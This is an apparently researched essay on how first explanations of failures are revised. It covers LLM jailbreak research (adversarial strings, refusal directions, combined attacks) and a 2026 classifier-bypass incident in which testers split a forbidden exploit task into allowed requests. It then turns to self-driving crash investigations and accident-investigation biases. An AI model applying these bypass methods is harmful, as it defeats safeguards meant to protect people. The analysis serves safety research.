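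They acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect, because they could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained these models. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair a prominent hypothesis and described the specific reasons for failure as poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the idea of mismatched generalisation to combined attacks. A model may resist several techniques separately but fail when they are combined, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training. This fits the results for Claude v1.3, where the combined attack succeeded on 66% of requests, more than the sum of the three separate rates.

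### Nonsense strings and the claim of universality

In 2023 Zou and colleagues used an automatic search to find strings of apparent nonsense that made models answer harmful requests. Some strings found on one model also worked on others, which led to a belief that such attacks were universal. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) suggested that a model might treat such a string as meaningful harmful text because the two lay close together in the model's internal representation. It left open why the strings transferred between models.

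The transfer turned out to be less reliable than many people had thought. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) repeated the search and tried the strings on 13 open models. On three of these, including the smaller version of Llama 2, the strings from the earlier work's best settings produced no increase in harmful answers. Strings found on one size of Llama 2 did not reliably work on the other. The team did reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5 and described its results as compatible with the original experiments, but it objected to the general claim that people had drawn from those experiments.

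"Universal" can also mean that one attack works on many different requests, and in that sense the claim held up better. Meade and colleagues found that most strings that worked on the more vulnerable models also worked on requests they had not been designed for. A company told only that universal attacks had been refuted might wrongly conclude that each string worked on just one kind of request.

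The study also linked resistance to training: models trained on people's preferences between answers were very hard to attack with these strings, while models that had only imitated example answers were highly susceptible, even when they looked safe in ordinary tests. One of the imitation-trained models answered 2.1% of plain harmful requests, close to the 1.0% of a model trained on preferences. Rarely answering such requests is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist an attack.

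Some jailbreaks written in ordinary language work on AI services from different companies. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) reported two, one of which used a fictional scenario. A filter for nonsense strings would not have stopped that one, though someone who thought the strings were the problem might have considered the filter a complete fix.

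### The parallel with adversarial images

A similar puzzle arose earlier in image recognition, where a tiny change to a picture, nearly invisible to people, can make a classifier label it wrongly. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found single changes that caused errors on most images and also worked well on other networks. This would be unlikely if the mistakes were unrelated quirks of particular networks, which had been a natural explanation. The researchers attributed the effect to the geometry of the boundaries that networks learn between classes of images.

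A later explanation was that part of the cause lies in the data. Images contain faint patterns that help predict the right label but that a small change can erase or imitate. A classifier that relies on these patterns is using real information that a person would not use. On this view, different networks make the same mistakes because they have learned the same fragile patterns from similar images.

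Both fields moved from explaining odd inputs to explaining what training had taught the model. The parallel is limited because, as Wei and colleagues point out, an adversarial image causes an error, while a jailbreak draws out an ability the model already has. A jailbroken answer may be accurate. Whether it counts as a failure depends on what the developer wanted the model to refuse, and developers sometimes change their minds about that.

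### Looking for refusal inside the model

Another explanation is that safety training mainly teaches a model to open with a refusal, so an attack that gets past the opening meets little further resistance. Wei and colleagues had suggested part of this in 2023, arguing that training on ordinary text makes a model much more likely to continue a reply than to abruptly reverse it.

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) looked for this conflict inside models and traced one type of jailbreak to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text. This explanation is more specific than saying that two objectives compete, because researchers can alter these heads and observe the effect. But the same heads may not matter in other types of jailbreak.

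In 2024 Arditi and colleagues proposed an even simpler mechanism, in which a single "direction" in a model's internal activity controls refusal. That activity is, at any point, a long list of numbers, and a direction is a particular way those numbers can change together. A jailbreak would then work by weakening the model's activity along the refusal direction.

Later studies found more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified regions of such directions, with up to five dimensions in every model tested. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) also found several directions, but argued that they are closely related and may all express one concept.

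*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) helps explain why one direction had seemed enough. It compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found typical similarity scores of only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core that all the refusals share, plus parts specific to each kind. The single-direction explanation was therefore partly right, but a defence that protected only that direction could miss the rest.

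All these studies look at how a model refuses, but some jailbreaks succeed before that stage. *Minionese* (2026) tested three models in many languages. In English, the main refusal direction clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but in the group of languages where the models did worst, the separation almost disappeared. The models seemed not to have detected the harm, so strengthening their tendency to refuse would help little.

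Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) describe the opposite case in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*. They show that small changes to a model's internal representation of a request can switch the model from refusing to answering, even though it still interprets the request as harmful. Such a model needs a firmer link between recognising harm and refusing, which more examples of harmful requests might not provide. An outsider who sees only the answer cannot tell which of the two failures occurred.

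### Patches as tests of a diagnosis

A patch shows which explanation a developer has acted on. A popular role-play attack that succeeded on 75% of requests with GPT-4 never worked on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. Claude even refused a harmless request presented in the same way. But at least one other attack still worked for each of the 32 harmful requests. The patch therefore worked if the diagnosis was that role-play fools the model, but it did not repair the general weakness.

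Something similar happened on a larger scale in June 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen conversations and block dangerous requests about hacking. On June 12, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, after learning of a jailbreak. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

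Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, was the company's first account. It described a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to find and fix flaws in a particular codebase. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the jailbreak revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

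Others disagreed about whether this was a failure. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the administration described it as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had reviewed the research, called it "the model working as intended" in an Atlantic report quoted by Willison (2026). Fable had refused to review some insecure code for security problems but agreed to fix it. Another post by Willison (2026) quotes an argument that removing this ability would make the model worse at repairing software.

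Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, gave a fuller account. Amazon researchers had found the technique, and in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The June 12 statement had not mentioned this. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

According to the new post, Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and the technique had unblocked one of those. This added detail to the first account, which had described the jailbreak as narrow without explaining where it fell among the behaviours the safeguards were meant to block.

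Anthropic then trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. That figure is good evidence that the classifier recognises the technique, but much weaker evidence about the underlying weakness, because Anthropic did not publish a rate for variations that the classifier had not been trained to catch. If the fault was one small gap, most of those variations should fail too. CNAS argues that the problem is more general because a system that learns the boundary between acceptable and forbidden requests from examples can only approximate it, so attackers will keep finding gaps. Anthropic largely agrees, and had said that perfect resistance was probably impossible.

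In its September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced that all users could now look for vulnerabilities in source code, though the classifiers would still block attempts to build working exploits. Much of what had counted as a bypass in June was permitted by September. This gives Moussouris's reading some support, because part of the problem was what Anthropic had chosen to prohibit, but it does not explain how the technique got past the original classifiers.

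Tests of Fable 5.1 exposed a weakness that no patch of this kind could fix. In ten sessions, outside testers split a forbidden task into smaller requests, each of which Anthropic's policy allowed. Four of these sessions led to a working exploit, each time with help from a second, less capable model. A classifier that judged every request correctly would still have allowed them all. To stop such attacks, a developer would have to recognise the purpose behind several requests, possibly spread over separate conversations.

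A patch that passes today's tests may also fail against later attacks. Anthropic had redesigned its classifiers to examine both sides of a conversation, not just the model's replies, to recognise attacks more easily. By January 2026, CNAS reports, 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of request. In February the UK's AI Security Institute introduced a stronger automated method of attack. In April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. This shows how quickly a result like Anthropic's can become out of date, though not that the January result was wrong, since the jailbreak was for a different company's model.

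### Error or refinement

Most of these revisions look like ordinary scientific refinement. Later researchers made Wei and colleagues' hypotheses more specific without rejecting them. The single refusal direction was a simplification that led others to look for more directions. But the claim that nonsense strings transfer reliably between models was wrong, even though the original experiments were sound. It failed when Meade and colleagues tested it on a wider range of models.

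The same simplification can do more harm in an incident report than in a research paper, because a company has to decide what to repair, while a researcher can publish a partial explanation and leave the rest to others. If the company treats one successful attack as the whole problem, it may declare the model safe too early. Before declaring it safe, the company could ask testers who have not seen the patch to get the same forbidden result from the patched model by other means.

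Outsiders can rarely run this check properly on a commercial model. Meade and colleagues concentrated on open models partly because a company might have patched a commercial model without telling anyone, and because they did not know what filters surrounded it. When an old attack stops working on such a model, the company may have fixed the general weakness or only blocked that attack.

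## First statements by police and companies compared with later findings

Outsiders can seldom check a company's diagnosis of an AI failure, such as a jailbreak it has patched. Serious crashes of automated vehicles are among the few exceptions. The vehicle records its speed and controls, and often its sensor data. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates some of these crashes and publishes its findings, which readers can compare with what police or the company said in the first few days.

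The best-known cases are famous partly because an early statement about them turned out to be wrong, so they are better evidence of how first statements go wrong than of how often they do.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a modified Volvo. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

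The next day Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle it was "very clear it would have been difficult to avoid this collision", whether software or a person was driving, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. According to Planetizen's *Tempe Police Chief*, Moir had watched video from the car and heard Vasquez's account that it was "like a flash". A day later she called the crash "unavoidable" in the Arizona Republic, according to Phoenix New Times' *Tempe Police Chief Regrets Premature Blabbing About Self-Driving Uber Crash*.

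Her conclusion follows fairly well from the video. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about 2 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At 44 mph, the car covered about 130 feet in that time. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked as hard as the road allowed would have needed about 170 feet to stop.

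But the camera made the road look much darker than it was. Four nights later, police drove the same car towards an officer in dark clothing, and the driver could see her from 637 feet away. The driver was going 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for, so the test probably overstates how far away Vasquez could have seen Herzberg. But the NTSB found that Vasquez had a clear line of sight to Herzberg from about 350 feet, 5.6 seconds before impact.

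In June, Tempe's own detectives concluded that the crash was "entirely avoidable". Vasquez had told police that she wasn't using her phone, but it had been streaming a television show for 43 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018). She told the NTSB that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no such activity.

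The NTSB agreed that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also worked out why the car had not braked:

- The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object.
- Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk.
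- It identified an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency braking, because false alarms could cause dangerous manoeuvres.
- After that second, braking within the system's limits could not prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften one. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

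Several other conditions pass the counterfactual test just as well as the operator's distraction does. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during autonomous driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber's simulation of its later software also avoided the crash. Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. The NTSB also criticised Uber for replacing two operators with one a few months earlier and for rarely checking the video of its operators. The NTSB was therefore partly making a judgement when it called the distraction "the" probable cause and the rest "contributing".

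Later findings contradicted the chief's claim that nobody could have avoided the crash. Herzberg's decision to cross there was still a contributing factor, and methamphetamine may have impaired her judgement in making it. The detectives were right about the distraction, but the NTSB also found faults in the software and the company behind it.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet as it pulled over, according to Smart Cities Dive. She survived with serious injuries.

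The fire department's first news release described a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle and did not mention the Nissan that hit her first. Early articles blamed Cruise. The company had a 14-second video showing the Nissan hitting her, and its leaders set out to correct the story.

Cruise and its owner, General Motors, later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what staff had known and disclosed. The firm interviewed 88 people and collected more than 205,000 documents. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, describes in unusual detail how a mistaken first statement persisted.

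| Time | What happened at Cruise |
|---|---|
| October 3, 12:16 a.m. | Press staff, unaware of the dragging, drafted a line that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after impact |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer posted evidence of the dragging in a channel with 77 employees |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discussed the dragging and decided not to change the public statement |
| 10:30 a.m. | Staff briefed federal regulators without mentioning the dragging aloud |
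| Into the afternoon | Press staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line |
| October 6 | Forbes published a local politician's claim that the car had dragged her |
| October 13 | Cruise deleted the line from its press notes |

The line was an honest mistake at first, but Cruise knew within a few hours that it was false. One interviewee recalled the leaders' reasoning that "we would lose credibility by editing" a statement they had already agreed on. The head of communications wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". The video that staff showed journalists ended at about the moment the Cruise car reached the woman.

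Whether Cruise meant to mislead regulators is less clear. Staff played or tried to play a full video that showed the dragging, and waited for questions. In three meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to deceive regulators, but it did not interview them and could not establish which video Cruise had shown California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24. When Quinn Emanuel's report came out in January 2024, the Justice Department was still investigating, according to Carrier Management (2024).

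Cruise also hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. Exponent confirmed that the Nissan had thrown the woman into the car's path. It attributed the dragging to the car's software, which misclassified the collision as a side impact and so made the car pull over instead of making an emergency stop. According to Cruise's summary of the findings, a mapping error contributed because the car did not register that it was already in the outermost lane. Stanford CIS (2024) objects that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the published analysis is heavily redacted, so outsiders can check only part of it.

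Cruise's statements correctly explained why she was hit, but the false line about a complete stop kept reporters from asking why the car dragged her, which was the question about Cruise's own product. On October 3, staff asked internally whether to ground the fleet until engineers could improve how the cars detected people close by or underneath. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". Cruise recalled the software in November.

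### Tesla in Texas, 2021 and 2026

Police can also blame an AI system for something it did not do. On April 17, 2021, a Tesla Model S left a residential road in Spring, Texas, hit a tree and burned, killing both men inside. Constable Mark Herman told reporters that investigators were 100% certain nobody had been in the driver's seat, according to InsideEVs. Many reports blamed Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

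Constable Herman based his certainty on where the bodies were. *Tesla Texas Crash in 2021 Caused By Model S Drunk Driver* reports that one man was in the front passenger seat and the car's owner was in the back. These positions show where the men died, but Herman treated them as showing where the men had been sitting when the car crashed.

In October 2021 the NTSB (2021) reported that both front seats had been occupied, based on steering wheel damage and data from the car's recorder. The driver had apparently moved to the back after the impact (Fortune, 2023). The NTSB's final findings, *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire*, reversed the constable's account nearly 22 months after the crash. The agency blamed excessive speed and loss of control by a driver impaired by alcohol and two sedating antihistamines. Autopilot could not have been working, because the road had no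 lane lines. According to Shepardson and Jin, the data showed that the owner had never used it.

A newer case is still open. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police he was using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's current driver-assistance system. Within days, Tesla's head of AI said the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%, according to the Free Press Journal.

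The preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) support both statements. The driver had engaged the system and then overridden it with the accelerator. Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, reports that this suggests the software was not to blame. The headline says a human was steering, but the NTSB's summary mentions only the accelerator. Nobody has yet established why the driver pressed it, or whether the car should have accelerated to that speed on a 30 mph street that ended at a junction. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause.

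### Amazon's outages of March 2026

Companies' other software failures rarely get an outside inquiry, so disagreements about them can last indefinitely. In March 2026 Amazon's shopping website had several serious outages in a week, one lasting six hours. *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary from the Wharton business school, reports that internal documents described a "trend of incidents" linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon replied that only one incident had directly involved AI tools. It said that incident happened because an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki", not because AI-written code was faulty.

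Amazon's explanation includes at least three causes: an outdated page, an agent that gave bad advice based on it, and an engineer who acted on the advice. By emphasizing the engineer, Amazon makes the incident sound like a human mistake, while the Wharton commentary treats it as evidence that AI agents don't understand what they read. Neither gives enough detail to show which repair would help most. Amazon should update the wiki if the agent repeated it accurately, but an update might not help if the agent misread the page. Amazon could test this by asking the agent the same question with the old page and with a corrected one.

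The "trend" in the internal documents is also hard to interpret without knowing how common AI-assisted changes are. If engineers used AI for 80% of all changes, about 80% of the changes that cause outages would be AI-assisted even if the tools didn't affect the risk. A share well above 80% would suggest that the tools increase the risk, or that engineers use them for riskier work.

Amazon responded by requiring more reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. This suggests it considered the tools part of the problem, though a cautious company might do the same while still unsure. Neither explanation can be judged right or wrong without the incident records.

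### What first speakers know and what they can lose

The table compares the speakers in these cases by the evidence they had and their interest in the answer.

| Speaker and claim | Evidence at the time | Interest in the answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe's police chief: the crash was unavoidable | Video that looked too dark, and the operator's account | No obvious personal liability | Reversed |
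| Uber's operator: she was not using her phone | First-hand knowledge | Possible criminal charges | Reversed |
| San Francisco's fire department: an autonomous vehicle had pinned a woman | The scene after the crash | None obvious | Displaced, if read as an explanation |
| Cruise: the Nissan caused the first collision | A 14-second video | Permits, lawsuits and reputation | Confirmed |
| Cruise: its car stopped at once | The same video, which ended too soon | The same | Reversed |
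| Constable in Spring: nobody was driving | The positions of the bodies | None obvious | Reversed |
| Tesla: the driver overrode the system in Katy | The car's data | Liability, sales and plans for driverless cars | None yet |
| Amazon: an engineer followed bad advice | Internal records | Customers' confidence in its site and tools | None yet |

Self-interest explains less of this than one might expect. The police chief and the constable had little obvious to gain, but they drew firm conclusions from poor evidence and were wrong. A retired police officer quoted by Phoenix New Times suspected that Moir had favoured a conclusion that suited the city, but offered no proof. Companies usually have much better data and a stronger reason to choose which parts to release. Their claims can still be true, as Cruise's claim about the Nissan was, so a company's self-interest is a reason to check its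 account but not enough reason to reject it.

A less selective sample may already exist. Condon reports that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has opened 46 special investigations into crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance technology over the past decade. Researchers could look up the first police and company statements on each crash and check them against the investigators' findings. The sample would still over-represent serious crashes, but nobody would have chosen the cases because the first statement was wrong.

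Liability also affects what people are willing to say. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so its investigators can describe a company's failings without deciding who should pay. A company's press release has no such protection, so the safest statement is often a narrow, true one about someone else's conduct.

Blaming a failure on human error or on the AI can sound like a complete explanation. In Tempe, police sought a manslaughter charge against the operator. If the inquiry had stopped there, Uber could have replaced her with a more attentive operator and kept the one-second delay in braking. Instead, before it resumed testing on public roads, the company removed the delay, kept the Volvo's emergency braking switched on and put a second operator back in the car. In Spring, Texas, blaming Autopilot drew attention away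 from alcohol and speed. The NTSB used the case to call for technology that detects drunk drivers and helps to limit speeding.

### Whether early statements should wait

People who speak early can argue that they label their statements as preliminary and that the public needs information quickly. Moir said "I suspect preliminarily" when she discussed Uber's responsibility, according to Trusted Reviews' *Cops say Uber self-driving car ‘not likely’ at fault for pedestrian death*, and she left open the possibility of charges against the operator. But she also used the words "very clear" and, a day later, "unavoidable". The headline of Jenkins (2018), *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault*, kept some of her caution with the word "likely", while the Chronicle reported in its headline that an early inquiry showed "no fault by Uber".

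Calling a statement preliminary also helps only if someone corrects it later. Tempe's police released the car's video three days after the crash, and Fortune (2018) could immediately question Moir's description. Her detectives then publicly contradicted her, although the retired officer had feared they would feel pressure to agree with their chief. Cruise had better evidence within hours but chose not to correct its statement.

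Public safety is a stronger reason to release facts early than to name causes early. Saying nothing can also do harm, since San Francisco's early reports might have blamed Cruise for longer if the company hadn't mentioned the Nissan. But people can usually take precautions before the public knows the cause. Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the Tempe crash, while the police chief was still suggesting that the car was not at fault. In San Francisco, anyone deciding whether to keep Cruise's cars on the road most urgently needed to know that one had driven on with a person underneath it.

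Facts published early can also correct a mistaken claim about the cause. The NTSB (2021) issued a preliminary report 23 days after the Spring crash. It warned readers not to draw conclusions about the cause, but the report included footage from the owner's home security camera that showed him getting into the driver's seat. This cast serious doubt on the claim that nobody had been driving.

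## Why investigators stop too early

Every cause has causes of its own, so an investigator could always go back one more step. A stop rule is the criterion for ending the search, and investigators seldom write theirs down. Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argues in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that the causes people name after an accident depend on a "pragmatic stop-rule". In 1990 he wrote that investigators commonly stop at a cause they recognise, at one they know how to cure, or when they lack the evidence to go further.

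These three reasons for stopping make some sense, but none of them shows that the explanation is true. Many causes are familiar because they are common, a cause that nobody can change is of little use in preventing the next accident, and nobody can examine records that don't exist. However, a familiar cause may be present in an accident that something else produced, and the missing evidence may have ruled out the explanation.

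Human error meets the first two conditions especially well. Most investigators have seen it before, and the usual remedies (retraining, stricter rules, more automation) are readily available. By the early 1990s, surveys attributed more than 70% of aviation incidents to the crew, but that figure partly reflects where investigators stopped. If a pilot misreads a confusing display, investigators who stop at the pilot record a human error, while those who go on to examine the display record a design fault.

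When investigators stop at a shallow level, later investigators usually only have to deepen their account. Premature closure, in which investigators accept an explanation without testing the alternatives, is worse because later evidence may reverse or displace that explanation, as happened with OpenAI's internal diagnosis of the July 2026 outage.

### Finding what the method looks for

Investigators also tend to find the kinds of causes that their methods direct them to. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined the assumptions in several accident investigation manuals and named the problem "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". All the manuals used what they called complex linear models, in which failures at several levels combine along a path to the accident. The manuals generally directed investigators to people, technology, organisation and information. The resulting causes reflected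 these assumptions, and each typically became a specific problem to fix. An investigator using such a method can easily miss the cause of an accident in which every part worked as designed but two of them interfered with each other.

An article from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) adds that investigators rarely see or acknowledge the model behind their method, and that many practical constraints limit an inquiry even when those in charge promise "to leave no stone unturned".

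Fixes also don't follow automatically from causes. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg, 2010) describes a rational ideal in which investigators identify the causes and then correct them, and argues that other influences on recommendations go well beyond the cognitive and political biases researchers usually mention. A list of recommendations is therefore a poor guide to what an inquiry found, let alone to what caused the accident.

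### United Airlines Flight 811

Several of these stopping points appear in the NTSB's investigation of United Airlines Flight 811, a case in which the missing evidence was later found. On February 24, 1989, a Boeing 747 was climbing out of Honolulu when its forward cargo door burst open at more than 22,000 feet. The escaping air tore a large hole in the cabin and swept nine passengers to their deaths. The crew landed the plane with only two of its four engines working.

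A ground worker normally closes this kind of door by holding a switch. Electric motors lower the door, pull it in and rotate eight latches around pins in the door frame. The worker then pushes in a handle, which moves a lock across each latch and operates a switch called S2 that cuts power to the door's motors. So there were two main possibilities. Either the latches had never closed fully and damaged locks had hidden the fault, or the latches had closed and something had forced them open again.

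FAA's *Boeing 747-122*, the US aviation regulator's account of the accident, explains that the early inquiry leaned towards human error because investigators had attributed three earlier door failures to ground staff. In one of the three, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 crashed near Paris in 1974, killing all 346 people on board. In another, a Pan Am 747 had to return to London in 1987 because its cargo door had come partly open.

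The Pan Am diagnosis was itself doubtful. Investigators thought that a worker had closed the door by hand and then wound the latches back open by mistake. The Seattle Times' *Terror In The Sky* (1992) reports that the worker denied this, and that winding them back would have taken more than 90 turns of a wrench. Boeing had found in laboratory tests that a stray electrical signal could open the latches in seconds. The FAA acknowledges that the Flight 811 accident later cast doubt on the Pan Am conclusion. An explanation that nobody had firmly established therefore helped make the same kind of cause look familiar two years later.

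The Roanoke Times (1990) reported that the NTSB voted 3–0 in April 1990 to accept its investigators' findings while the cargo door was still three miles under water. A library summary of the resulting report, NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report*, attributes the accident to an "improperly latched cargo door". The board believed earlier use had damaged the locks so badly that they could slide into place over partly open latches. Mechanics had operated the door by hand in December 1988, which might have caused such damage. But the ground staff said they had closed it electrically on the night of the accident and had seen nothing wrong.

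NTSB's *Explosive Decompression-Loss of Cargo Door in Flight* (1992) explains that a year after the accident the board was not sure anyone would ever find the door, so it went ahead with the evidence it had, even though a Navy vessel was due to become available for a search that June. Boeing had recommended leaving the cause undetermined. The company had an obvious interest in that answer, but it was also a fair description of the evidence. Tests after the Pan Am incident had already shown that the latch motor could overpower undamaged locks.

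The Navy recovered the door in two pieces in September and October 1990, from a depth of 14,200 feet. The locks were in the locked position, with the latches jammed against them and nearly open. The damage was consistent with a motor having driven the latches into the locks from behind, and not with years of rough handling. Tests also counted against the first account. Even on the badly damaged Pan Am door, a worker could not fully close the handle if the latches were more than 20 turns from fully closed. The latches on the recovered door were much further open than that.

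In June 1991 short circuits opened the cargo door of another United 747, at JFK Airport in New York. This confirmed that faulty wiring could open such a door, although that plane's wiring ran through a type of conduit that the Flight 811 door did not have. The board adopted its revised report in March 1992.

| Question | NTSB in 1990 | NTSB in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the ground staff latch the door properly? | No | Yes |
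| What condition were the locks in beforehand? | Damaged by earlier use | Sound enough to work, but too weak to resist the motor |
| Why were the latches open in flight? | They had never closed fully | Faulty wiring or a faulty switch let the motor open them before takeoff |
| Did it matter that United had missed a required inspection? | Cited as a failure | Not a factor, according to the findings |
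| Were Boeing and the FAA too slow after the Pan Am incident? | Yes | Yes |

On how the door opened, the 1990 account is reversed. Its criticism of Boeing and the FAA is confirmed.

The 1992 account has gaps too. The NTSB found that the S2 switch, as recovered, would have let power reach the door while the plane was on the ground. But the switch had spent 19 months in the sea, and nobody could tell whether it had worked before the accident. Much of the relevant wiring was never found. The board concluded that the motor had most likely opened the latches before the engines started, but could not identify the source of the power. Someone who reads only the FAA's later account will come away more certain than the investigators were, because it gives a failed S2 combined with a short circuit as the most likely explanation.

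Outsiders had argued for an electrical cause before the Navy found the door. Kevin Campbell, whose son died in the accident, examined the plane, collected documents and built copies of key door parts. He believed that a stray signal had opened the latches as the plane passed 22,000 feet. The 1992 report ruled this out because the door had no power by that point in the flight. Campbell was right that the cause was electrical but wrong about when it acted. His case shows how easily an investigator can stop too early, by finding a real flaw in one version of a rival explanation and then discarding every version of it.

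The first finding did less harm than it might have, because the most urgent repair was needed under either explanation. In July 1988 the FAA had ordered airlines to reinforce the locks with steel, but gave them 18 to 24 months to do it. United had scheduled the work on this plane for April 1989, two months after the accident. The FAA sped up the programme in March 1989, long before anyone had settled the cause. Other repairs depended on the diagnosis. In 1992 the NTSB recommended cutting all power to a door once it is shut, which would not help if a worker failed to latch it.

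### Naming the most probable cause

The board's choice in 1990 was easier to defend than it now looks, as an example with invented numbers may help to show. Suppose an investigator judges from the earlier door failures that bad latching is four times as likely as an electrical fault, a probability of 80%. The staff then testify that the door closed normally. If such testimony is three times as likely after an electrical fault as after bad latching, the odds fall from 4:1 to 4:3, so bad latching is still the more likely cause, at 57%.

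An investigator who had to name one probable cause at that point could reasonably choose bad latching, but would still have a 43% chance of being wrong. A report that gave only the leading explanation would not show that risk. Now suppose the recovered door's condition is 20 times as likely if the fault was electrical as it is if the latching was bad. The odds of bad latching to an electrical fault become 4 to 60, and the probability of bad latching drops to about 6%.

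The calculation depends heavily on the precedents. If the investigator had distrusted the earlier diagnoses and started from even odds, the same testimony would have reduced the probability of bad latching to 25% while the door was still on the seabed. Wrong diagnoses in closed cases can therefore mislead investigators working on open ones.

### When to commit

Some people keep to a diagnosis even as evidence against it accumulates, which safety researchers call fixation. The opposite mistake is to keep gathering evidence when they need to act. *Behind Human Error*, a 1994 review of safety research by Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, describes this as a trade-off people face in an emergency between acting early on limited information and waiting for more data and considering other explanations while the situation may be getting worse.

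The book's example is Apollo 13, the spacecraft that had an explosion on its way to the Moon in 1970. Flight director Glynn Lunney had to decide whether to close a valve on one of the fuel cells. Controllers had already closed the valve on another, and closing this one as well would leave the main craft without two-thirds of its power supply, even if oxygen pressure then recovered. Seventy-nine minutes after the explosion, Lunney was still asking whether the fall in pressure might be levelling off. His staff checked once more and told him it was not. He then gave the order to close the valve, with no way of knowing that the explosion had already shut it. He later described his behaviour as "stalling".

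Lunney's caution made sense because he could not undo the step. Accident investigators, however, can reopen a case and replace a published report, as the NTSB did within two years. Waiting for the door would also have done little harm, provided that the urgent repairs went ahead.

*Cloud-OpsBench* found that AI models that diagnose cloud software also commit to an explanation too early. Telling a model to keep looking helps only if it uses the extra time to test other explanations.

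### The effect of knowing the outcome

Anyone who investigates an accident already knows how it ended. In experiments from 1975, reprinted as Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), students in Israel read 150-word accounts of obscure historical events and psychological cases. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes without knowing which had occurred. Four other groups made the same estimates after being told which outcome had occurred, but three of these groups were told a false one.

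One account described a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 such comparisons across the events and versions, the reported outcome seemed more likely to those who thought it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

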